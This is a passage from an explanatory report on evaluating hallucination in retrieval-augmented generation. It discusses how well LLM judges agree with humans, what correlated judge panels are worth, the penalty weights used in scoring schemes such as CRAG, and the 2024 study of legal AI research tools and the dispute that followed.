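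Automatic judges can be severely biased towards reporting hallucinations. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used three judges on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked hallucinations. The judges labelled only 25.6%, 21.6% and 2.3% of the answers that people had marked as free of hallucinations the same way. All three still ranked the methods for repairing hallucinations in the same order, but their estimates of the improvement differed by a factor of up to about nine. A biased judge may therefore be good enough to choose between methods but not to estimate how often a system hallucinates.

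Some apparent judge errors are mistakes in the human labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed summaries on which language models had disagreed with a dataset's original labels. They judged that 83% of the disputed cases from one dataset and 73% from another contained a hallucination. The models' measured accuracy rose when the new labels replaced the old ones. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes an apparent false alarm in which a RAG answer avoided the error the researchers had planted but seemed to contain a different one.

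### Citation support in the TREC evaluation

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 submissions. For each sentence, both decided whether the first cited passage supported all of it, part of it or none of it. On 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels and made 6,742 judgments. This table gives the share of judgments in each combination, with some cells worked out from the published totals:

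| Human label | GPT-4o: full support | GPT-4o: partial support | GPT-4o: no support | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| Partial support | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| No support | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o total | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label 56% of the time. Given how often each used each label, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.33. GPT-4o was more generous than the assessors in 31% of cases and stricter in 13%. If sentences with no support were counted as hallucinations, the hallucination rate would be 18% by GPT-4o's labels and 35% by the assessors'.

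The human and automatic rankings agreed much better. When Thakur and colleagues averaged each submission's support scores, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was above 0.79, so about nine in ten pairs of submissions came in the same order in both. With TREC's nugget lists, automatic scores were also more reliable for ranking systems than for individual questions.

When GPT-4o and a human assessor disagreed, the assessor was sometimes wrong. Another person rejudged a sample of 537 disagreements and, on the 22 topics, agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. The assessors had sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a long passage. GPT-4o sometimes missed unsupported details at the end of a sentence, or counted a passage as partial support when it was only on the same theme. Because the sample contained only disagreements and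 one person reviewed it, it doesn't show whether GPT-4o or the assessors were more accurate overall.

On the same disagreements, Llama 3.1 405B, a second language model, agreed with GPT-4o more strongly than the independent person did, with a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Part of this agreement may come from a shared tendency, since both models labeled about half of the sample "partial support", while the independent person labeled half of it "full support". A second language model is therefore a poor substitute for a second person when checking an automatic judge.

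On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The labels may have helped them notice evidence they would have missed, or may have swayed them toward GPT-4o's choice. The topics were also different, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of showing the labels.

### Which scores are hardest to judge?

Judges do best with short answers that they can compare with a reference. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, two language models relabeled 1,770 outcomes that a program had scored by strict text matching. They agreed with the program about 96% of the time, with kappas of 0.93 and 0.94. Many disagreements arose because the program couldn't read an answer's formatting.

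Song, Park and Kim (2026), in *MAVIS*, tested a judge on several scores using the same long answers. MAVIS contains questions about images, which systems answer using retrieved text and pictures. People and GPT-4.1 scored 600 answers from two models, each with three retrieval settings. The table gives the correlation between the human and automatic scores, and the kappa between human annotators:

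| Score | What the judge assesses | Human–judge correlation | Human–human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How fully the answer covers each required fact | 0.733 | 0.648 |
| Relevance | How well each sentence addresses the question | 0.855 | 0.659 |
| Grounding recall | How well the cited documents support each sentence | 0.903 | 0.588 for both grounding scores |
| Grounding precision | How well each cited document supports its sentence | 0.803 | 0.588 for both grounding scores |

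Completeness had the lowest correlation and grounding recall the highest, even though people agreed least about the labels behind grounding recall. One likely reason is that correlations tend to be higher when the answers' scores differ widely. GPT-4.1 scored GPT-4o's grounding recall at 76.9% with text retrieval and 38.4% with image retrieval, while GPT-4o's completeness ranged only from 30.4% to 42.5% across the three settings. A judge that can detect only large differences would therefore do better on grounding recall.

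Correlation also ignores constant errors. A judge that scored every answer exactly 20 points too high would still have a perfect correlation. These figures support using GPT-4.1 to compare answers, but they don't show that its percentages are accurate.

The order of difficulty may vary by task. In the medical study, experts agreed less about factuality than about completeness. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with two experts on 88% of labels for hallucination and 84% of labels for whether the answer fitted the resolution of the user's case. The check covered only 60 responses, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points, and the difference may be due to chance.

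### Metrics from four libraries

Developers often take ready-made metrics from an evaluation library. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested metrics from four such libraries (Ragas, RAGChecker, DeepEval and Opik) on a RAG system at the telecommunications company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about a collection of 479 business documents. The system retrieved five passages for each question, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

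Two evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the answer was factual, relevant and suitably detailed, and a 4 meant it was factual but either lacked useful information or included too much unimportant information. Answers with small errors and unnecessary "I don't know" replies earned a 3, incorrect answers a 2 and off-topic answers a 1. The correlation between the two evaluators' scores was 0.85.

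| Metric | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker's answer metrics, especially recall | Human scores | Very strong |
| METEOR, an older measure of word overlap | Human scores | Surprisingly strong |
| Four metrics named "hallucination" or "faithfulness" | Human scores | Weak |
| Opik's check for harmful content | Human scores | None |
| RAGChecker's claim recall, a measure of search | Human scores | Close to 0.7 |
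| Share of the needed words that the search found | Human scores | 0.35 |
| DeepEval's contextual precision, a measure of search | Share of the needed words found | Above 0.5 |

The hallucination and faithfulness metrics don't use the reference answer, so they miss omissions that lower the human scores. Their weak correlations with those scores therefore show that they measure overall quality poorly. They may still detect unsupported claims well, but human ratings on a single scale from 1 to 5 can't show whether they do.

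Claim recall also predicted the human scores well, which is harder to explain because it depends only on the search, not on what the system wrote. Brabant suspects it partly reflects how easy a question is. A metric that measured only a question's difficulty would correlate with human scores, because systems answer easy questions better. But it would give every system the same score, so it would be useless for choosing between them.

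Brabant tested only one RAG system, so couldn't separate these effects. The paper recommends testing at least two systems and checking whether a metric gives higher scores to the answers people prefer to the same question. The sample is also small. With 96 questions, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.79. For these reasons, Brabant doesn't present the results as a ranking of the libraries.

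### Panels of judges

Some evaluators have several models vote on each label. This reduces the effect of one model's peculiar mistakes but can't remove mistakes that most of the models share. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, which closely resembles RAGEval's three labels. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. The majority label was right for 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The test deliberately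 included many pairs on which people disagree, so accuracy would probably be higher on clearer cases.

Even when all nine models agreed, about 9% of their labels were wrong. On 51 pairs, every model chose a wrong label. The panel labelled 26 of these pairs as contradictions when most people had not, including 14 where the right label was "neither". In RAGEval, this error would count omissions as hallucinations, as with the one-sided judge, and adding more of the same models to the panel wouldn't correct it.

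Stronger models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but with an error correlation of 0.56 they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are accurate enough. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. On a second test, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best.

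Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. If ten judges vote on 100 items, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 independent observations. On samples of 100 items from one category, Hossain and colleagues got a statistically significant result 79% of the time when they treated the votes as independent, but only 52% of the time when they treated each item as one observation.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, provide evidence from RAG. They compared ways of combining ten judges' grounding scores on three existing datasets. The table shows how well each method agreed with the datasets' labels, only some of which came from people:

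| Method | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Simple average of ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Average with weights learned from labeled examples | 0.65 |
| Panel chosen separately for each answer | 0.68 |

A simple average did worse than the best single judge, while the two weighted panels did better. One of these panels uses features such as an answer's length and vocabulary to predict which judges will be reliable for it, which is useful because the best judge varied between tasks. Both weighted panels still need human-labeled examples. Judges also did worse on long answers, which were more often only partly unsupported.

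Li and colleagues also found improvements for completeness, but that evidence is weaker. They had few human completeness labels, so for RAG they made incomplete answers by deleting sentences from reference answers. Detecting a deleted sentence may be easier than deciding whether a real answer covers a fact in different words.

### What a validation should report

A validation should report how often the judge and people agree on each label, along with a table of their disagreements. If the judge's errors are consistent, an evaluator can use the table to correct the judge's totals. The one-sided judge labeled half of all omissions as contradictions, so the 25 omissions it reported for system B imply 50 real ones. The other 25 were among the 35 contradictions it reported, so the true number of contradictions is 10. An evaluator can't correct the totals of the judge that guessed between the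 two labels, because they would be the same however the errors were split between omissions and contradictions.

The correction works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every system. If it scores just one model five points too high, the ranking may change, even though the same error on every model would leave it intact. The validation should therefore cover several answering models, including cautious and verbose ones, and give a separate table for each.

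Each figure also needs a confidence interval. If a judge gets 80 of 100 independent labels right, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 71% to 87%. Key points from the same answer are not independent, so the evaluator should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole questions.

Testing a judge on rare labels takes a larger sample. If people find only 20 contradictions and the judge recognizes 10 of them, its true recognition rate could be from about 30% to 70%. GPT-4o contradicted 13.79% of the key points in the English part of the nine-model comparison, so finding 100 contradictions in its answers would take about 725 key points, or roughly 180 questions with four points each. Zhu and colleagues' check had 105 questions per language.

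## How do scoring rules change which system comes out ahead?

Even if a judge labels every key point correctly, the evaluator still has to decide how much weight to give false statements and each kind of question. These decisions can change how the systems rank even when the labels stay the same.

### Subtracting a penalty for false statements

One way to combine completeness and key-point hallucination is to subtract a multiple of the second from the first:

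Score = completeness − w × key-point hallucination

The weight w is the number of correct key points needed to make up for one contradicted key point. Omitted points add nothing and cost nothing. Zhu and colleagues don't combine their scores, but their published results on English questions show what would happen if they did:

| Model | Completeness | Key-point hallucination | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 3 | Score at w = 9 |
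|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.36 | 13.79 | 55.6 | 28.0 | −54.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.37 | 15.72 | 52.7 | 21.2 | −73.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 65.38 | 16.41 | 49.0 | 16.2 | −82.3 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 64.41 | 15.50 | 48.9 | 17.9 | −75.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.61 | 15.12 | 48.5 | 18.3 | −72.5 |

Qwen2-7B stated 1.77 percentage points more of the key points correctly than Llama3-8B, but it also contradicted 1.29 percentage points more. If a contradicted key point subtracts w times what a correct one adds, Qwen2-7B leads until w reaches about 1.37 (1.77 / 1.29), and Llama3-8B leads above that. By w = 3, the order of the three open models is fully reversed, and at about w = 7.9 Llama3-8B also overtakes GPT-3.5-Turbo.

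GPT-4o comes first at any weight because it has both the highest completeness and the lowest hallucination. The weight can change the order of two systems only when one system's answers contain more correct facts than the other's and also more false claims.

The gaps between the open models are too small to show which was better. Zhu and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and the standard error of each average could be as high as 1.5 points. The tie would move to w = 0.6 if Qwen2-7B's lead in completeness were one point smaller, and to w = 2.1 if it were one point larger. In the validation test, the judge's English completeness scores also differed from the human ones by 3.85 points, more than any gap in completeness among these three models.

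The ranking of search methods is just as sensitive to w, the weight on hallucination. With Llama3-8B writing the answers to English questions, the embedding model BGE-M3 gave slightly higher completeness than the keyword method BM25 (64.08% against 63.80%) but also slightly more hallucination (17.03% against 16.61%). BM25 comes out ahead once w exceeds about 0.67.

### Errors as a share of the facts addressed

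Llama3-8B contradicted 15.12% of the English key points and GPT-3.5-Turbo 15.72%, so Llama3-8B appears slightly more reliable. But Llama3-8B also left out more of them. To find how often a model was wrong when it did address a key point, divide hallucination by the share of points addressed:

Conditional hallucination = hallucination / (completeness + hallucination)

For Llama3-8B this is 15.12 / 78.73, or 19.2%, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo it is 15.72 / 84.09, or 18.7%. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now ahead, but half a percentage point is again too little to separate the models.

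The original Ostrell answer contradicts one key point, which is 20% of all five and 25% of the four it addresses. The company can use the 20% rate to see how much of the required information will reach the employee in a false form, while the employee can use the 25% rate, the conditional one, to judge how far to trust a statement about a required fact. Like claim hallucination, the conditional rate favors short answers, so it should be reported with completeness.

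### The mix of questions

Zhu and colleagues' averages by question type give all seven types equal weight, which differs from DragonBall's own mix. The table shows Llama3-8B's completeness on English financial questions with three ways of dividing 2,560 tokens of retrieved text:

| Question type | Share of DragonBall | 20 passages of 128 tokens | 10 passages of 256 tokens | 5 passages of 512 tokens |
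|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information integration | 22.21% | 77.77% | 82.77% | 71.60% |
| Factual | 19.35% | 86.00% | 92.00% | 86.00% |
| Summarization | 17.28% | 58.92% | 54.26% | 60.12% |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 16.10% | 76.00% | 78.70% | 79.03% |
| Numerical comparison | 10.40% | 79.33% | 68.67% | 63.33% |
| Unanswerable | 7.51% | 48.00% | 48.67% | 54.00% |
| Temporal sequence | 7.15% | 82.00% | 79.67% | 67.67% |
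| **Average, equal weights** | | 72.6% | 72.1% | 68.8% |
| **Average, DragonBall's weights** | | 74.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |

With five passages, switching to DragonBall's own mix of question types raises the average from 68.8% to 71.1%. The answers are the same, so the whole increase comes from the weights. The switch also puts ten longer passages ahead of twenty short ones, because the longer passages did best on factual and integration questions, which count for more in DragonBall's mix, while the short ones did best on numerical comparisons, which count for less.

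The reversal is too small to guide the choice of settings. Each type has only 50 questions, so the standard error of an average over all seven types could be nearly three points, while the leads are 0.5 and 0.7 points. Neither set of weights reflects what users ask. DragonBall's shares come from how Zhu and colleagues generated and filtered the questions. A company could instead weight each type by how often it appears in a log of its employees' questions.

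Unanswerable questions can distort an average more seriously. With five passages, Llama3-8B's average completeness was 64.2% on answerable English medical questions and 71.3% on answerable financial ones. Including unanswerable questions hides this difference, changing the averages to 69.0% for medicine and 68.8% for finance, because the model correctly declined 98% of the unanswerable medical questions but only 54% of the unanswerable financial ones.

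### CRAG's scale

Some tests build the penalty into the grades. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG*, introduced a set of 4,409 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general knowledge, with web pages and a structured database for systems to search. Each answer receives one of four grades:

| Grade | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | Correct, with no hallucinated content |
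| Acceptable | 0.5 | Useful, but incomplete or with minor errors |
| Missing | 0 | "I don't know", an empty reply or a request to clarify the question |
| Incorrect | −1 | Wrong or irrelevant |

The average is called truthfulness, but an answer can also lose half a point for an omission and two points for being off-topic. When language models grade the answers, "perfect" and "acceptable" become one grade worth 1. Truthfulness is then the share of accurate answers minus the share of incorrect ones. This is the formula above with w = 1, applied to answers instead of key points.

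CRAG's instructions to human graders list wrong numbers among the major errors. The original Ostrell answer would therefore probably get −1 because the fine it gives is false. That is the same score as the wholly invented reply and worse than a refusal. The reply that states only K1, K2 and K3 would probably get 0.5. Subtracting key-point hallucination from completeness instead gives the original answer 40% and a refusal zero.

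### When is a fact worth stating?

A penalty determines how confident a system should be before it states a fact. Suppose a correct fact earns 1 point, a false one costs w points and an omitted one earns nothing. If the fact has a chance p of being right, the expected score for stating it is

p − w(1 − p).

This is positive when p(1 + w) > w, so stating the fact is worthwhile only if

p > w / (1 + w).

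| Penalty w | Minimum chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any chance above zero |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The first row describes ordinary accuracy scoring, under which a system should always guess. In the earlier example of ten facts with confidence estimates of 95%, 80% and 50%, a system should state the facts at 95% and 80% if the penalty is 3, but only those at 95% if the penalty is 9.

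An evaluator can choose w by estimating how much harm a false fact does relative to the benefit of a correct one. If a correct fact saves an employee ten minutes of searching and a false one wastes an hour and a half, w is 9. The rule assumes that the system's confidence estimates are accurate and that all facts are equally useful. With RAGEval's scores, even a very large penalty would not apply to invented details such as Brill's new safety manager.

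CRAG's half-point grade adds a safer option. Suppose a system is sure that the regulator fined Ostrell but unsure of the amount. If graders would call an answer without the amount acceptable, it earns 0.5. Adding the amount earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so if p is the probability that it is right, the expected score is 2p − 1. This exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 75%, so the system should leave out the amount unless it is at least that confident, even though the penalty is only 1.

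### Did retrieval help?

The penalty can decide whether retrieval appears to improve a model at all. Yang and colleagues tested models with and without retrieved web pages and database entries, and told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. These are the results on 1,335 questions, graded automatically:

| Model | Accurate | Incorrect | Missing | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 20.0% |
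| GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3 70B alone | 32.3% | 28.9% | 38.8% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 70B with retrieval | 40.6% | 31.6% | 27.8% | 9.1% |

Retrieval raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 10.1 points but lowered its truthfulness by 6.6. For every 100 questions, the model gave about 10 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. Only 38% of the net increase in answers was correct, below the 50% needed for retrieval to improve the score when w = 1. Retrieval improves GPT-4 Turbo's score only if w is below about 0.6. For Llama 3 70B, about 75% of the net increase was correct, so retrieval improves its score if w is below about 3.

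Yang and colleagues blame irrelevant search results for the extra false answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have added retrieval to both models without noticing that GPT-4 Turbo's incorrect answers had more than doubled.

People also graded five commercial systems. The table gives the published truthfulness scores, which use w = 1, and scores recalculated for w = 3. The last column weights the question types by how often they occur in real use.

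| System | Equal weights, w = 1 | Equal weights, w = 3 | Traffic weights, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 50.6 | 14.8 | 60.5 |
| Gemini Advanced | 49.3 | 16.1 | 59.3 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 41.5 | −8.6 | 41.8 |
| Meta SG | 41.4 | 9.4 | 50.5 |
| Perplexity.ai | 34.9 | −15.7 | 45.9 |

Weighting by traffic moved ChatGPT Plus from third place to last. It had been level with Meta SG and fell nearly nine points behind, a gap that is probably too large to be due to chance. A higher penalty for wrong answers also separates the two systems, because ChatGPT Plus answered nearly everything and was wrong on 25.0% of the questions, while Meta SG declined 21.8% and was wrong on 16.0%. Gemini Advanced also passes Copilot Pro at w = 3, but only by about a point.

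The recalculated scores don't show how well these 2024 products could have done under a penalty of 3. A system designed for that penalty, or given it in the prompt, might have declined to answer more often. Evaluators who use a penalty should therefore tell developers what it is before the test.

### Refusals and unanswerable questions

When a scoring scheme gives a refusal zero and a wrong answer less than zero, a system that rarely answers can outscore one that gets more questions right. A program that always said "I don't know" would have a truthfulness score of zero on CRAG, better than five of the eight models tested without retrieval. One of the other three, an older model called FLAN-T5-XXL, gave no answer to 81.9% of the questions and got 9.4% right and 8.7% wrong. Its score of 0.7 put it ahead of Llama 3 8B, which answered 23.7% correctly but 33.8% incorrectly and scored −10.1.

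A refusal can also be the right response, and schemes differ in how they reward it:

| Scheme | Refusing an answerable question | Responding to a question with no valid answer |
|---|---|---|
| RAGEval | 0% completeness, 100% irrelevance | 100% completeness for saying that the documents lack the answer |
| CRAG | 0 | 1 for pointing out a false premise, 0 for "I don't know" |
| Magesh and colleagues' legal study | Incomplete | Correct if the tool refutes the false premise or says it found no pertinent sources |

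CRAG gives no special credit for recognizing that the retrieved text is inadequate. Yang and colleagues estimate that the first five web pages contain the answer to about 69% of the questions, and all 50 pages to about 85%. When the answer is missing, a system restricted to those pages should say so, but it then gets the same zero as a system that had the evidence and overlooked it.

RAGEval does reward such a refusal, which raises the confidence a system needs before answering. Suppose a question has one key point and a chance q of being unanswerable. Refusing then has an expected score of q, so answering is worthwhile only if

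p > (w + q) / (1 + w).

With q = 20% and w = 1, the system should be at least 60% confident instead of 50%.

This credit also gives a positive score to a program that refuses every question. In the nine-model comparison, one question in seven was unanswerable, so such a program would have a completeness of about 14% and no hallucination. It would outscore GPT-4o in English once w exceeded about 4. Reporting answerable and unanswerable questions separately would make the blanket refusal obvious, because the program would have 0% completeness on the first group and 100% on the second.

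### Weighted sums, gates and separate scores

A gate fails any answer that contains an error, however much of the rest is right. It can separate two systems that a weighted sum scores equally. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions, with five key points per question. System X states four points correctly in every answer and contradicts the fifth. System Y gives 80 perfect answers and 20 in which it contradicts all five points. Both systems state 400 points correctly and contradict 100, so a weighted sum gives them the same score, but a gate passes none of X's answers and 80 of Y's.

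| | Completeness | Key-point hallucination | Answers that pass the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| System Y | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The systems tie at every value of w, but the gate fails all of X's answers. An evaluator can't calculate the gated result from published averages, because it depends on whether the errors are spread across many answers or concentrated in a few.

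A gate makes sense when one error can make an answer useless. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a brief may face sanctions, however many of the other citations are real. A gate also prevents many correct but minor facts from offsetting a serious error in the score. But it doesn't reward cutting errors from five to one, and it penalizes long answers, which have more chances to contain an error. A gate that applies only to critical facts, such as the size of a fine or whether a law is still in force, would reduce both problems.

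Weighted sums are better suited to answers that remain useful with some errors, since they give credit for each correct fact and each error removed. But a published sum applies the same weight for every reader. An employee preparing a rough summary might reasonably choose w = 1, while a lawyer preparing the company's defense might choose w = 9, so a sum published with w = 1 would be of little use to the lawyer.

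Separate scores let each reader choose a weight, which is unnecessary when one system is better on everything. They don't determine a ranking when each system leads on something, as on EnterpriseRAG-Bench, where keyword search led on correctness and the agent on completeness. Companies can also advertise whichever score makes their system look best. A good compromise is to publish the separate scores along with the share of answers containing any error and the value of w at which the leading systems swap ranks.

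### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues studied legal research tools in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in April 2025. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or a citation that didn't support its claim, but they reported accurate, incomplete and hallucinated answers separately.

The tests ran between March and May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the tools appear to be older versions, and LexisNexis had released a second generation of its tool before the study came out in the journal. The results therefore describe the products as they were at that time.

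The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance to avoid choosing ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that varies between courts or has changed, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. People graded every answer. Another grader, who hadn't seen the original labels, matched them on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

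| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

The last column can be calculated from the other three. Some figures vary slightly between accounts. The paper also gives Westlaw's accuracy as 41%, and Stanford HAI's summary, *AI on Trial*, puts Westlaw's hallucination rate above 34%.

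Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate depends heavily on the denominator. It was about the same as Lexis+ AI's when all questions counted, but more than twice as high as Lexis+ AI's when incomplete answers were left out. Its overall rate was low mainly because so many of its answers were incomplete. Lexis+ AI comes first at any penalty w, but second place depends on w. Westlaw's tool is ahead of Ask Practical Law AI until w reaches about 1.5. At a w of about 3.8, even Lexis+ AI scores zero, the same as a system that refuses every question.

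Counting an answer as hallucinated if it contains any error probably hurt the score of Westlaw's tool, whose answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, lengthening its answers to 350 words would raise its rate to about 31%. On this rough estimate, length explains less than half of the gap.

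### The dispute over the legal study

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. In a statement reproduced in Price's *New Findings* (2024), it said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also objected that the study had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", when the executive was talking about the Westlaw tool.

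Magesh and colleagues reply that Thomson Reuters had denied three requests for access to its Westlaw tool and had marketed the Practical Law database for general legal research. The company provided access after the first version of the paper came out. The Westlaw tool then gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which supports the company's view that the Westlaw tool was better suited to the task. But it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

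Thomson Reuters disputed this result too. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) quotes the company's claim of about 90% accuracy in internal tests, "based on how our customers use it". Mike Dahn, the company's head of Westlaw product management, later questioned the emphasis on error rates in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), complaining that the discussion had ignored how much harm errors do and how useful an answer with an error can be. He is essentially arguing against a gate. Magesh and colleagues partly agree, saying that a flawed answer may still help a lawyer begin researching a question.

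LexisNexis used the first version in its marketing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) emphasized that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as Thomson Reuters's. LexisNexis also wrote that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. Under its narrow definition, a link to a real case can keep that promise even if the case doesn't support the answer. Magesh and colleagues would count such an answer as a hallucination. LexisNexis told Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, that its own research had found a lower hallucination rate.

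Different questions may explain part of the gap between Thomson Reuters's 90% and the study's 42%. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and say that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. But giving more weight to the study's ordinary legal research questions wouldn't close the gap, because accuracy was highest on the questions with false premises. For the gap to close, customers' questions would have to be much easier within each category, or Thomson Reuters would have to define accuracy more leniently. Finding out which is true would require grading both sets of answers by the same rules.
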